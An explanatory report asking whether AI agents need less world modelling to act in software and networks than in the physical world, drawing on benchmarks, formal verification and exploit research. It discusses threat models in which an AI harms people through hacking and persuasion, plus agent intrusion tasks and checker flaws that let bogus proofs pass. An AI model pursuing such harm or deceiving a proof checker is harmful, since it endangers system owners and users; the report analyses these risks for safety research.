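# Do software and network environments demand less world modelling than the physical world?

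## The claim and the concepts needed to test it

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting on something outside itself. It takes an action, such as running a command, editing a file or moving a robot arm, then observes the result and chooses its next action. Most current agents combine a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, with a scaffold, the surrounding software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. A world model is whatever lets an agent predict how its environment will change, with or without its own actions. Researchers disagree about whether language models really have world models. The disagreement matters for safety because an agent that cannot foresee the results of its actions may be unable to carry out a dangerous plan. One position is that software and computer networks demand much less world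 modelling than the physical world does. If that is right, an agent could do serious harm through computers even if it could not do simple physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

### The sceptical argument and the reply

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and a Turing Award winner, is among the best-known sceptics. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he called present systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" and said that almost no agentic system can predict the outcome of its own actions. In a debate with the physicist Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, reported by The Decoder, he argued that AI becomes dangerous only if it becomes autonomous, and that language models pose no existential threat at present because they cannot truly plan. On this argument,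 a system without a world model cannot plan and therefore cannot be a dangerous general agent.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, accepts the premise but concludes that the systems are unsafe to rely on. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (June 2025), he described language models of the time that could recite the rules of chess but then made illegal moves, which he attributed to their having no stable record of the board. LeCun similarly warned at Brown that acting without predicting the consequences might be dangerous. The same alleged defect is therefore used to argue both that agents are too clumsy to take over anything and that their clumsiness makes them liable to break things. This report examines the sceptical argument for the first conclusion.

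Some critics dispute the claim's factual premise. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, reviewed the much-cited case of OthelloGPT, a small network that learned only from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Simple classifiers could read the board position from the network's internal activity with 99.5% accuracy, and when researchers altered that internal record, the network's predicted moves changed to match. Later work suggested that the record is a large collection of local rules with no compact model behind it, and Mitchell judged the evidence for abstract world models in language models to be weak. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* makes the counterargument that human world models are messy approximations too. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, rejects the dichotomy between language models and world models, and treats language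 models as a degenerate special case of world models. There is also a theorem that sufficiently capable agents must contain a world model.

The reply examined here is that, even if language models predict the physical world badly, how good a world model an agent needs depends on where it acts. LeCun leaves room for this. In *AI for the Real World*, an interview with Gamble, whose investment firm backs LeCun's company, he exempted coding and mathematics from his criticism because, he said, the reasoning in those fields consists of manipulating symbols. Ankit comes closest to explaining why in *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models*. Writing code resembles chess, he argues: the system is deterministic, the rules are explicit, no hidden state matters, anyone can check the result, and nobody is playing against you.

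*Stuxnet, not Skynet* responds to people who feel that computers cannot hurt anyone because they have no arms and legs. It argues that mundane weapons, including cyberweapons, are sufficient for mass killing. *Memetic Judo #2* describes a scenario in which an AI has expert skill in hacking, programming and persuasion and needs no skill in physical manipulation. Combined with the point about code, the full reply is that harm done through software needs a weaker world model than harm done by physical action, so an AI's weakness in the physical world is little reason for reassurance.

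Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, complicates the claim. Its makers had to know how centrifuges fail as well as how computers do. A software attack meant to cause physical damage still requires some modelling of the physical world.

### Intrusion and operations

Intrusion tasks are one of two kinds of work that supply most of the evidence on how agents cope with real networks. The agent tries to enter a computer network and reach something the owner has not given it access to, such as a customer database. In a penetration test, security specialists do this with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the job in test networks of 25 to 50 machines as getting into the network, moving between machines, and carrying data out. Much of the interest in automating this work comes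 from a shortage of people. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) cites an estimate that the world lacks 4.7 million cybersecurity experts.

Operations is the work of keeping a service running. For example, when customers complain that payments fail, the agent reads logs and measurements, works out which of a few dozen interlocking programs is at fault, applies a fix, and checks that the fix keeps working and has broken nothing else. An operator normally has passwords and documentation that an intruder lacks, and works on a system with live users. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) separates agents that act on a resettable copy of a system from agents that act on the live one, and points out that a single short request from a program may affect a working bank or hospital.

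### Three premises

The reply depends on three claims about digital environments: that text can represent them, that they follow formal specifications, and that they give quick feedback.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* that agents built on language models mostly interact with their surroundings through webpages, code repositories, terminals and APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. The claim about text starts from the fact that a language model can read all of these directly. LeCun points out that a dictionary has a finite number of words, while the list of things that might happen next in a video is practically infinite.

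*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes digital environments as governed by program semantics, so anyone can check a prediction by running the program, and as branching heavily through error codes, permission checks and edge cases. It also attributes exact laws to the physical world, since a physics engine can check whether a predicted motion obeys Newtonian mechanics. Both domains therefore have exact laws, and a better way to distinguish them is that a program can serve as its own simulator, provided the agent has a copy to run.

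The evidence for quick feedback is the uneven record of reinforcement learning, a method in which agents learn from the results of many attempts. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper on world models as intermediaries between agents and the real world, observes that agents trained this way became superhuman in games, mathematics and coding, where each attempt takes few resources, but that this success did not carry over to domains where attempts take many. These domains include robotics and also machine-learning engineering, which happens entirely on computers but is slow because each experiment takes time. The resources needed for an attempt therefore depend not only on whether a domain is digital or physical.

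Ankit limits his own analogy with chess. He writes that many fields are like chess in their technical core but like poker in practice, because other people hold private information and adapt to what you do. He lists security among the fields where this will matter. Writing a correct program and breaking into a guarded network both involve acting on software, but his conditions hold far better for writing the program.

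### States, observations and beliefs

Testing these premises requires more exact terms. The state of an environment is all the facts about it that affect what happens next. An observation is what the agent receives, such as a line of output or a camera image. A transition is the step from one state to the next, given an action, and it may involve chance. Hidden state is the part of the state that the observations do not show, and partial observability means that the agent must act while some of the state is hidden.

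LeCun defines a world model as a system that takes the current state and an imagined action and predicts the next state. Marcus has a stricter definition, which requires a lasting, updatable record of particular things and their properties, as in a database or a physics engine. The broad definition given at the start covers both and does not specify how complete a model must be. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, stresses that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. Mitchell advises asking what questions the model should be able to answer.

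The standard mathematical description of acting with hidden state is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Chu and colleagues write it as a tuple of seven parts, here with $S$ for the set of states:

$$(S, A, \Omega, T, O, R, \gamma)$$

$A$ is the set of actions and $\Omega$ the set of possible observations. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $O(o \mid s)$ is the probability of observation $o$ when the state is $s$. The reward $R$ scores outcomes, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief state $b$, a probability for each state the environment might be in. After each action and observation it revises the belief:

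$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto O(o_{t+1} \mid s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

The sum predicts where the action has probably led. The factor in front weights each possibility by how well it explains the new observation, and $\propto$ means the results are then rescaled to add up to one.

Suppose every request to a web service times out. An agent assigns a 50% probability that the program has crashed, 30% that it is overloaded, and 20% that it is running normally behind a firewall rule that blocks the route to it. The agent restarts the program and sends another request. A restart fixes a crash 80% of the time and an overload 50% of the time, but has no effect on a blocked route. Before seeing the result, the agent should therefore expect a healthy service with probability 55%, a crash with 10%, an overload with 15%, and a blocked route with 20%. The request times out again. A healthy service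 would have answered, so the agent rules that out and divides the other three probabilities by their total of 45%, which gives about 22% for a crash, 33% for an overload, and 44% for a blocked route.

The timeout message is identical both times, but the blocked route has gone from the least likely explanation to the most likely. The belief changed because the agent has a transition model, meaning it knows what a restart does and does not repair. Without that knowledge, it would have no particular reason to stop restarting.

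*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model, a popular kind of world model built from text, as a text generator that predicts the next observation from the history and the agent's action. Such a model could predict the second timeout in the example perfectly without identifying which of the three causes produced it. Actions can also change the state without any visible sign. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) notes that deleting a file may produce no informative output. The agent finds out later, if another program tries to use the file. This matters more in some digital environments than in others. *Qwen-AgentWorld* contrasts web search, where the conversation so far carries the state, with terminals and operating systems, which keep an internal state that each action alters.

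### Four meanings of "less"

The claim that software demands "less world modelling" can mean at least four different things, and a premise that supports one may not support another.

"Less world modelling" can mean that the state is smaller, so fewer facts affect what happens next. The premise about text does not support this, because a large state can still be easy to write down. A network of 50 machines has 2,450 ordered pairs in which the first machine either can or cannot open a connection to the second, and that does not count facts about the software each machine runs. A robot stacking two blocks may well have fewer facts to track. Formal specification gives somewhat more support, because it can rule facts out. For example, the result of a calculation does not depend on the temperature of the room, as long as the hardware works.

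The claim can also mean that the model is easier to learn. The premises about text and quick feedback both support this reading. Bariach, in *When AI & Human Worlds Collide*, contrasts the abundance of digital data with physical data, which people must gather through real actions in real time. Li and colleagues mention one project, WebWorld, that used an automated pipeline to collect 1.06 million real sequences of web interaction. But a model can be easy to learn and still have to be large. Language models, for example, learned English despite its enormous vocabulary.

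A third reading of the claim is that an agent's predictions can be less accurate in software. Quick feedback is the obvious argument for this, since an agent that sees the result of each step can correct a wrong guess by trying again. That works when the result is visible and the step is reversible, but the silent deletion of the file may be neither. Physical action doesn't always require precise predictions either. In LeCun's example of a pen balanced on a hand, you know that the pen will fall when you let go, but not in which direction, and he wants world models to discard that kind of detail on purpose. A fair comparison of how much error each domain tolerates therefore has to specify the task and the level of detail first.

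The remaining meaning is that the world model can sit outside the agent. Li and colleagues describe systems in which the language model writes a program that makes the predictions when run. Formal specification supports this reading, and so do some of Marcus's own examples. He lists databases, file systems and the internal maps of video games as proper world models of the kind language models lack, but an agent with the right tools and permissions can query a database or list a directory whenever it needs to. Marcus calls outside tools such as web search only a partial workaround, and an outside model is clearly limited to cases where someone has the database or the code, which operators often have and intruders often lack. It also moves the work of prediction without reducing it. The move still matters a good deal for the question of danger, because the sceptical argument concerns what language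 models contain, while what an agent can do depends on everything connected to it.

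## How much of a digital environment text can represent

A language model that controls a robot needs something to translate camera images and joint positions into a form it can use. Software requires little of this translation because people wrote most of the environment as text. Source code, configuration files, administrators' commands and program logs are all text. When a command fails, the error message often gives the reason in plain English.

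Language models have also trained on a great deal of this material. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen team, 2025) describes a model whose first training phase covered 8 trillion tokens (word fragments), about 30% of which were code. Records of how computers respond to commands are easy to find too. For *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen team gathered public recordings of terminal sessions, logs of agents' tool calls, and traces of running programs.

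Graphical displays must first be converted to text. Browsers and operating systems can list the buttons, fields and labels on the screen in a structure called an accessibility tree, and the Qwen team used these lists in place of images. This conversion loses some information. The team's largest model beat all the others they tested on text-based domains but came fifth on graphical ones, which the team attributes to the other models' training on images.

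### Written, unshown and unrecorded state

An environment can have a text interface without having all its state in text. Written state is recorded where the agent can read it, such as in a file it has permission to open. Unshown state exists inside the machines and could in principle be printed out, but the agent's observations do not include it. It includes the memory contents of a running program, the exact timing of events, the sessions of other people using the same server and, in a network, machines that the agent has not yet found. Unrecorded state affects what happens next but is not stored in any file or computer memory, such as a cable that is about to fail or a colleague's plan to restart the server at six o'clock.

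Better permissions or tools can turn unshown state into written state. For instance, an administrator can list the programs running on a server, but a visitor to its website cannot. Unrecorded state, such as the colleague's plan, stays hidden whatever permissions the agent has, so the agent would have to ask the colleague.

### Predicting the next observation

One way to test the premise about text is to train a language world model and count how often it predicts correctly. Researchers let an agent work in an environment and record each action $a$ together with the observation $o$ that follows. They then train a language model on these records, adjusting its parameters $\theta$ to make the real observations as probable as possible:

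$$\max_\theta \sum_t \log p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t}, a_{\le t})$$

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, did this with small models of 7 and 8 billion parameters in five text environments. They recorded 40,000 runs each in ALFWorld (household chores), SciWorld (simple science experiments) and TextWorld (text adventures), and 70,000 in WebShop, a simulated online shop. For StableToolBench, a collection of calls to software tools, they used 160,000 existing examples.

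They scored the models in two ways. The first score is the share of next observations that the model predicts word for word. For the second, an agent carries out a whole task inside the world model, and the researchers replay its actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replayed actions divided by the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

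| Environment | Model given the full starting state? | Next observation exactly right | Average consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Yes | 99.87% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | Yes | 98.60% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | No | 70.60% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | No | 79.05% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | No | 48.90% | Not measured |

The near-perfect scores come from the two environments where the researchers gave the world model a full description of the starting state. An agent in ALFWorld cannot see into a closed drawer, but the description given to the world model listed the drawer's contents. The low score in TextWorld is partly an artefact of the scoring, because several wordings can describe the same state but only one counts as correct.

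ALFWorld and SciWorld also depict physical settings, and they were easier to predict than the two environments that imitate real digital services, the shop and the tools. This suggests that an environment is predictable when it has few relevant facts and fixed rules, and a digital environment may have neither. It does not show that houses are easier to model than websites, because a text version of a kitchen leaves out nearly everything that makes kitchens hard for robots.

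The amount of training data needed follows the same pattern. Accuracy in the first three environments stopped improving after about 20,000 runs, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters was large enough to learn their main rules. The shop needed about 70,000 runs, and accuracy on tool calls was still rising at 160,000 examples.

AgentWorldBench, the benchmark that accompanies *Qwen-AgentWorld*, is closer to the environments in which agents really work. It contains 2,170 test cases from runs by leading agents in seven domains. A language model acting as judge compares each prediction with the real output and rates its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality, which gives a score from 0 to 100. The largest Qwen-AgentWorld model, which learned from millions of recorded interactions, scored as follows:

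| Domain | Score |
|---|---|
| Software engineering | 68.49 |
| Desktop operating systems | 67.89 |
| Terminals | 57.73 |
| Web pages | 50.98 |
| Web search | 37.82 |

The model averaged 58.71 over all seven domains, just ahead of GPT-5.4, which scored 58.25 without this special training. The judge follows different instructions in each domain, so small differences between domains mean little. The low score for search is easy to explain, though, because search results depend on what is on the web that day, and the model has no record of that. Terminals scored about ten points below graphical desktops, even though terminals are pure text.

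If an output follows from what the model already has, such as the result of a calculation, the prediction must match it exactly. The scoring accepts plausible guesses about much of the state that the model is not shown, such as files and software versions that were on the machine before the run began. An invented process number counts as correct if it has the right form. This is reasonable because no simulator could guess the real number, but even a perfect score would not show that a model had the whole state right.

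The Qwen team also removed graphical runs from the training data if they were disrupted by network errors or by CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. They removed steps where nothing changed, usually because the system was slow to respond, since these might have taught the model to predict that actions do nothing. But an agent on the live web meets all of these problems, and a world model trained on the cleaned data has had less chance to learn about them.

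Some of what these models learn carries over between domains. When the Qwen team used only terminal data in the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, the terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0 and the web search score from 20.2 to 32.0. Facts about the particular environment still help. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* presents Trace2Env, a system that compiles recorded runs into a reference book, which a language model consults as it simulates the environment. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the simulator, the reference book and a running record of the state raised the terminal score from 55.76 to 65.42 and the web score from 54.23 to 59.55. Adding recorded examples to a bare description of the interface raised the terminal score by about 2.5 points, but general rules drawn from the same recordings did not help on their own.

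Better prediction also makes better agents, which suggests that acting in software requires a good deal of world modelling. The Qwen team trained a smaller model only to predict observations and then tested it as an agent. On terminal tasks, the accuracy of its explicit predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%, and its success rate rose from 33.25% to 39.55%. In one task, a mail server kept rejecting messages to a mailing list. Before the training, the model treated the server as choosing a delivery route before checking whether the recipient existed, and it kept changing the routing settings until time ran out. After the training, it got the order right, added the addresses to the list of valid recipients and completed the task.

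### Tracing a program line by line

The premise about text should hold best for simple programs, because the programming language fixes what each line does. Meta's Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters, learned partly from recordings of more than 120 million Python functions. Each recording pairs the line that runs (the action) with the values of the function's local variables (the observation). One example in *CWM* is a short function that takes two numbers, a and b, and copies a into a variable called y. A loop then runs b times while a counter, i, goes up from 0. Each time, the loop multiplies y by i and adds the result to y ("y += y * i" in Python). The function then returns y. With a = 1 and b = 3, the loop runs three times, with i equal to 0, then 1, then 2.

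| Line that runs | Value of i | Value of y afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| y = a | none yet | 1 |
| y += y * i | 0 | 1 + 1 × 0 = 1 |
| y += y * i | 1 | 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 |
| y += y * i | 2 | 2 + 2 × 2 = 6 |
| return y | 2 | 6, which the function returns |

The model has to write out all of these steps, including which line runs next. On CruxEval, a test with short Python functions, it predicted the final output correctly 87.7% of the time when it wrote a full trace, 94.3% when it reasoned in ordinary language, and at most 66.6% when it had to answer immediately. Reasoning in ordinary language took more than twice as many tokens as writing a trace. About 97% of the intermediate states in its traces matched the real ones exactly. The model could also often tell whether a small program would ever stop.

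The traces contain only the part of the state that was convenient to record. Meta's team recorded local variables but left out global variables, which the whole program shares, and effects outside the program, such as changes to files. The team's experiments with smaller models suggest that this limits what models can learn from traces. Adding traces to the training data raised accuracy on CruxEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. But the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses bugs from real software projects, stayed at about 18%. It rose to 22.1% only when the team added records of agents working in software environments.

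In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) found that some of the model's errors occurred because traces grew too long for the space available. Most of the others involved strings (text values), which made up 46% of the correct outputs on CruxEval but 73% of the wrong predictions. Rahmani then tested chains of simple operations, each applied to the result of the one before. The model got all 70 five-operation chains right when the values were not strings, but numbers, lists or other types. With strings, its accuracy was 75% for chains of two and 25% for chains of five. It performed individual string operations correctly about 95% of the time, so it would have got about 79% of the five-operation chains right if the errors were independent.

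Rahmani attributes the language model's particular trouble with text to the fact that it receives tokens rather than individual characters. The characters "-." form a single token when they stand alone, but that token does not appear when the same characters occur inside "a-.-.b". A model asked to split the longer string at "-." may therefore fail to find where to split it. The pattern of errors fits this explanation, although Rahmani did not test a model that reads characters directly.

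In another experiment, the model tracked five variables through up to 128 rounds of reshuffling. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 rounds, mostly because the model lost its place in the program and wrote down the wrong next line, which made every later state wrong too. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model was still right 90% of the time after 128 rounds, so it could work out what each line did.

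Predictions for whole programs seem less reliable, although the measures are not directly comparable. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that predicts what a machine-learning program will print before it runs. Its predictions agreed with the real output 59.4% of the time, or 62.8% when it also had to predict some structured details, such as the type of error.

### From one step to many

Errors matter more when a model has to build on its own predictions. If each prediction is right with probability $p$ and errors are independent, the probability that $n$ predictions in a row are all right is $p^n$. Ten predictions would all be right about 99% of the time at the 99.87% accuracy from ALFWorld, but only about 10% of the time at the 79.05% from WebShop.

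*CTE-Bench* (2026) measured this effect with language models that simulate software whose state changes from call to call. The first wrong response typically came at the second or third call. For the best model, at most 9.8% of test scenarios were still free of errors after ten calls, and 1.2% after forty. Accuracy on individual calls also declined as the simulation went on. For DeepSeek V4-Flash, it fell from 66.9% over the first ten calls to 53.6% over the last twenty.

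Many errors do not affect whether a task succeeds, which is why plans made in the simulated WebShop still succeeded about two-thirds as often as plans made in the real environment. The simulation diverged from the real environment mainly because the model could not reproduce search results. When Li and colleagues started the simulation with real search results, the consistency ratio for GPT-4o as the shopping agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

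Other errors make a simulation useless as a guide to action. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* describes a test in which a language model given only a prompt simulated ALFWorld. An agent completed 97% of its tasks in this simulation, but when the researchers replayed the same actions in the real ALFWorld, 3% of the tasks succeeded. In one case, the agent used a "put" command that ALFWorld does not support. The simulator responded that the object was in place, and its later output was consistent with this mistake. Plausible text over many steps is therefore poor evidence that a model is tracking the state correctly. With Trace2Env as the simulator, the agent completed 88% of tasks in simulation and 85% on replay.

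The length of web pages is another problem. A page may take up thousands of tokens, although a typical click changes only a few elements, according to Li and colleagues' survey of text world models. Some developers therefore train models to predict only the change. This shortens each prediction, but in an experiment the survey cites, descriptions of changes lost their value fastest as the agent planned further ahead.

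### Live and shared systems

Most of these tests use recordings or environments that researchers can reset. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) consider a company workspace with millions of files and records, which many people share and privacy rules may forbid copying. An agent cannot safely try out several plans there, because a file deleted under one plan is gone for the other plans too. The state is also far too large to fit in a prompt, even though nearly all of it may be text.

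One proposed simulator looks up facts in the real system before it predicts the result of an action. It may read files, query databases and search logs, but it may not change anything. In tests on simulated customer-service, app and office tasks, agents that used it to choose among plans had a success rate 40.07 percentage points higher, on average, than agents whose simulator worked from a single prompt. Their lead over agents with a specially trained simulator was 12.36 points.

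A proof in the same paper shows why it helps to look things up one at a time. A customer's record may point to an account, the account to a policy, and the policy to the exception that decides what happens next. Suppose that the answer lies $D$ lookups away and that each lookup selects one of $K$ possible next items. A simulator that reads each item before it chooses the next needs at most $D + 1$ reads. One that must choose everything in advance needs at least

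$$\left(1 - \delta - \frac{1}{\beta}\right)K^D$$

reads, where $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of error and $\beta$ is the length of the answer in bits. With ten possibilities at each of three lookups, a 10% error rate and a ten-bit answer, that means at most 4 reads for the first simulator and at least 800 for the second.

An agent with broad read permission can handle a large written state by looking up only the few facts that matter. But this method assumes that the real system does not change while the simulator is reading it. In a shared workspace, someone may edit a record just after the simulator reads it, and the prediction will then describe a state that no longer exists. An agent without read permission has to guess, and no agent can look up state that nobody recorded.

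## Formal specifications and the behaviour of deployed software

An agent that cannot look up a system's state may still be able to predict what the system will do from a description of what it should do. A formal specification is such a description, precise enough to use in a mathematical proof. For a sorting program, it might require that the output contain the same items as the input and that no item be larger than the one after it. Someone who knows this can predict what the program returns for any list of numbers without reading its code. This specification leaves out running time and memory use, so they cannot predict either from it.

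Most software has no formal specification. Dullien, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, remarks that programmers' specifications are often missing or highly incomplete. The premise that digital environments follow formal specifications is therefore true of only a small part of them. That part is still the fairest place to test the premise, because if a specification is a poor guide to software that someone has proved correct, it will hardly be a better guide to other software.

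### What a proof of correctness shows

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. seL4 is a small kernel, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly when its developers first published a proof of its correctness. Heiser (2026) says the breadth and depth of its verification are still unrivalled. Security- and safety-critical systems now use it.

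The specification of seL4 describes what each request to the kernel may do. Its developers used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, to prove a statement of this form:

$$A \Rightarrow B(\text{code}) \subseteq B(\text{specification})$$

Here $A$ is a list of assumptions, and $B$ is the set of behaviours that the code can produce or that the specification allows. If the assumptions hold, the code does only what the specification allows. The kernel therefore never crashes and is free of some common programming errors, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. An agent could predict the kernel's responses from the specification alone, as the premise suggests.

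seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the contents of $A$. The main items are:

| Assumption | Detail |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on ARM processors |
| The boot code starts the kernel in a consistent state | About 1,200 lines |
| The hardware works as the formal model predicts | Nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions |
| No other device overwrites the kernel's memory | Drivers for devices with direct access to memory need proofs of their own |
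| The compiler translates the C code correctly | On some processors an automatic tool proves this, if the developer uses the right compiler settings |

The kernel's developers think these assumptions are much more likely to cause trouble than a mistake in the proof assistant. The seL4 project also warns that some properties hold only on certain platforms and configurations, and that users may expect behaviour that the proofs do not cover.

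### Unverified code, hardware and settings

Compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor, are a good test of how much a proof helps. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. The team compiled each program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If their outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, produced code that evaluated 1 as greater than 255.

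One of the compilers, CompCert, came with a proof of correctness covering most of its work. Csmith exposed six wrong-code bugs in CompCert's front end, which first reads the program and was not covered by the proof. Two more bugs came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor's instructions, though the next tool in the chain caught the bad output. The team found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimising stages, but found some in the optimising stages of every other compiler. By early 2011, CompCert's main developer had extended the proof to more of the front end, and about six years of processor time spent testing the latest version had found no wrong-code bugs.

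In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several servers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, to keep the copies consistent. The team found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
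|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server failed when a request arrived in pieces, because the code expected it to arrive whole |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could pass an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | One did not require that a repeated request take effect only once |
| Verified protocols | 0 | The team searched for more than eight months |

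Nine of the shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. An agent that knew only the specification would have predicted these servers' behaviour well as long as messages arrived whole and no machine failed at a bad moment. Its predictions would have been wrong under unusual conditions, which can arise by chance but which an intruder may also be able to cause deliberately.

Tools that check proofs have bugs too, and in 2026 AI helped people find several. In July the developers of Lean, a language for writing both programs and machine-checked proofs, fixed a flaw in the core that decides whether a proof is valid. Lean (2026) credits the discovery to Patrick Hulin, who worked with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, another flaw came to light days later through an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole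 numbers. Either flaw let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. According to Lean's release note (2026), the second flaw also got past the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) then demonstrated a bug that made a bogus short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear to pass. These flaws matter mainly when someone sets out to deceive the checker, and the developers fixed each of them quickly.

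Hardware can undermine a proof about the software that runs on it. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, and the program's output is unaffected. But the discarded work changes which data are in the cache, the processor's fast memory, and another program may be able to detect the change by measuring how long certain operations take. Spectre, a family of attacks disclosed in 2018, exploits this effect to read secrets from programs whose code may fully satisfy its specification. The proof that seL4 does not leak secrets covers information that the kernel stores, but not timing. Better software cannot fully solve the problem either. Researchers who examined several x86 and Arm processors found no instruction that would clear some of the internal state involved.

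Predictions about a machine's behaviour also depend on its settings. Operators usually keep a record of how each server should be set up, but people make urgent changes by hand and some updates fail, so servers end up differing from the record and from one another. Engineers call this configuration drift. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, where obsolete code sent out millions of unintended orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Even a perfect specification of the new software would not have helped predict what the eighth server did.

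### Behaviour that the specification leaves open

A program can also surprise people without violating its specification. The C standard, for example, leaves a great deal open. Yang and colleagues count 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 version, any of which removes all guarantees about what the program does. Another 52 kinds are unspecified, meaning the compiler may choose among several options and need not choose the same one each time.

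The largest value that an ordinary 32-bit integer can hold is 2,147,483,647. Adding 1 to it often produces −2,147,483,648, because the processor runs out of digits and wraps around. But the standard makes this overflow undefined, so compilers may assume that it never happens. Yang and colleagues found that popular compilers therefore treated "x + 1 > x" as true for every x, even though the same compilers produced the wrapped value when computing the sum itself. They also describe a case from Native Client, Google's software for running untrusted programs safely. A routine edit introduced an undefined operation into a security check, and the compiler turned the check into an instruction that did nothing, so the source code contained a check that the running program did not perform.

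Protocol standards are mostly written in prose, which programmers can misread. For *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), Philipp had AI agents write security software and prove properties of it, and an automatic prover confirmed all 49,280 statements it had to check. An agent implementing SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, swapped two of the values that go into each encryption key. Every proof still succeeded because the specification did not cover the order of those values. The mistake appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities that escaped verification in two cryptographic libraries. One was an inconsistency in byte order between alternative versions of the same code, which caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

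The SSH standard was clear on the point the agent got wrong, but experts can also disagree about what a standard term means. IronFleet's specification was meant to ensure linearizability, which means roughly that a group of servers behaves like one machine handling one request at a time. A network may deliver the same request twice, and Fonseca and colleagues argued that the specification should have required the servers to carry it out only once. The developers replied that linearizability, as they understood it, did not require this. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* attributes bugs in software built on Raft, another protocol for keeping servers in agreement, partly to programmers' assumptions about matters that Raft's formal specification does not cover.

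IronFleet's servers in fact ignored repeated requests, so applications could come to rely on this. Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once a system has enough users, each of its observable behaviours will have somebody depending on it, whatever the documentation guarantees. To show the risk, Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection against repeats by changing seven lines of code, and the altered server still passed verification. A payment application that relied on the protection might then charge a customer twice. To predict the effect of an update, an operator therefore has to know both what the specification requires and what users depend on, and the users' dependencies may not be recorded anywhere.

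### Weird machines

Intruders often look for behaviour that designers did not know was possible. In *Exploit Programming*, Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011) treat a successful attack as proof that someone was wrong about what the system could compute. They use the term "weird machine" for the unintended computer that an attacker finds inside the intended one.

Dullien gives a formal definition. The designer has in mind an intended machine, with a set of states and rules for moving between them when an input arrives. The program imitates this machine on a real computer, whose possible states $Q$ fall into separate groups:

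$$Q = Q_{\text{sane}} \cup Q_{\text{transitory}} \cup Q_{\text{weird}}$$

A sane state represents a state of the intended machine, and a transitory state is a harmless step between two sane states. All other states are weird. A programming mistake or a hardware fault can put the computer into a weird state, and the program then keeps applying its usual rules to data that no longer mean what the programmer assumed. Each further input changes the state, so whoever chooses the inputs is programming a machine that nobody designed, which Dullien calls a weird machine.

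Dullien's example is a server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under its own password, and reveals a secret to anyone who sends the right password. Secrets and passwords are 32-bit numbers. The security requirement is that an attacker who has exchanged $n$ messages with the server should do no better than guessing:

$$P(\text{attacker obtains the secret}) \le \frac{n}{2^{32}}$$

After a million messages, for example, the probability should be at most about 0.02%.

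Dullien then wrote two versions of the server. One stores its data in an array, and the other uses linked lists, in which each entry records where to find the next. The attacker may flip a single bit of the server's main memory at any moment. Dullien proved that this gives no significant advantage against the array version, because an attacker who cannot flip a bit could achieve as much with at most 10,000 extra steps. In the linked-list version, however, flipping one bit is enough to obtain the secret.

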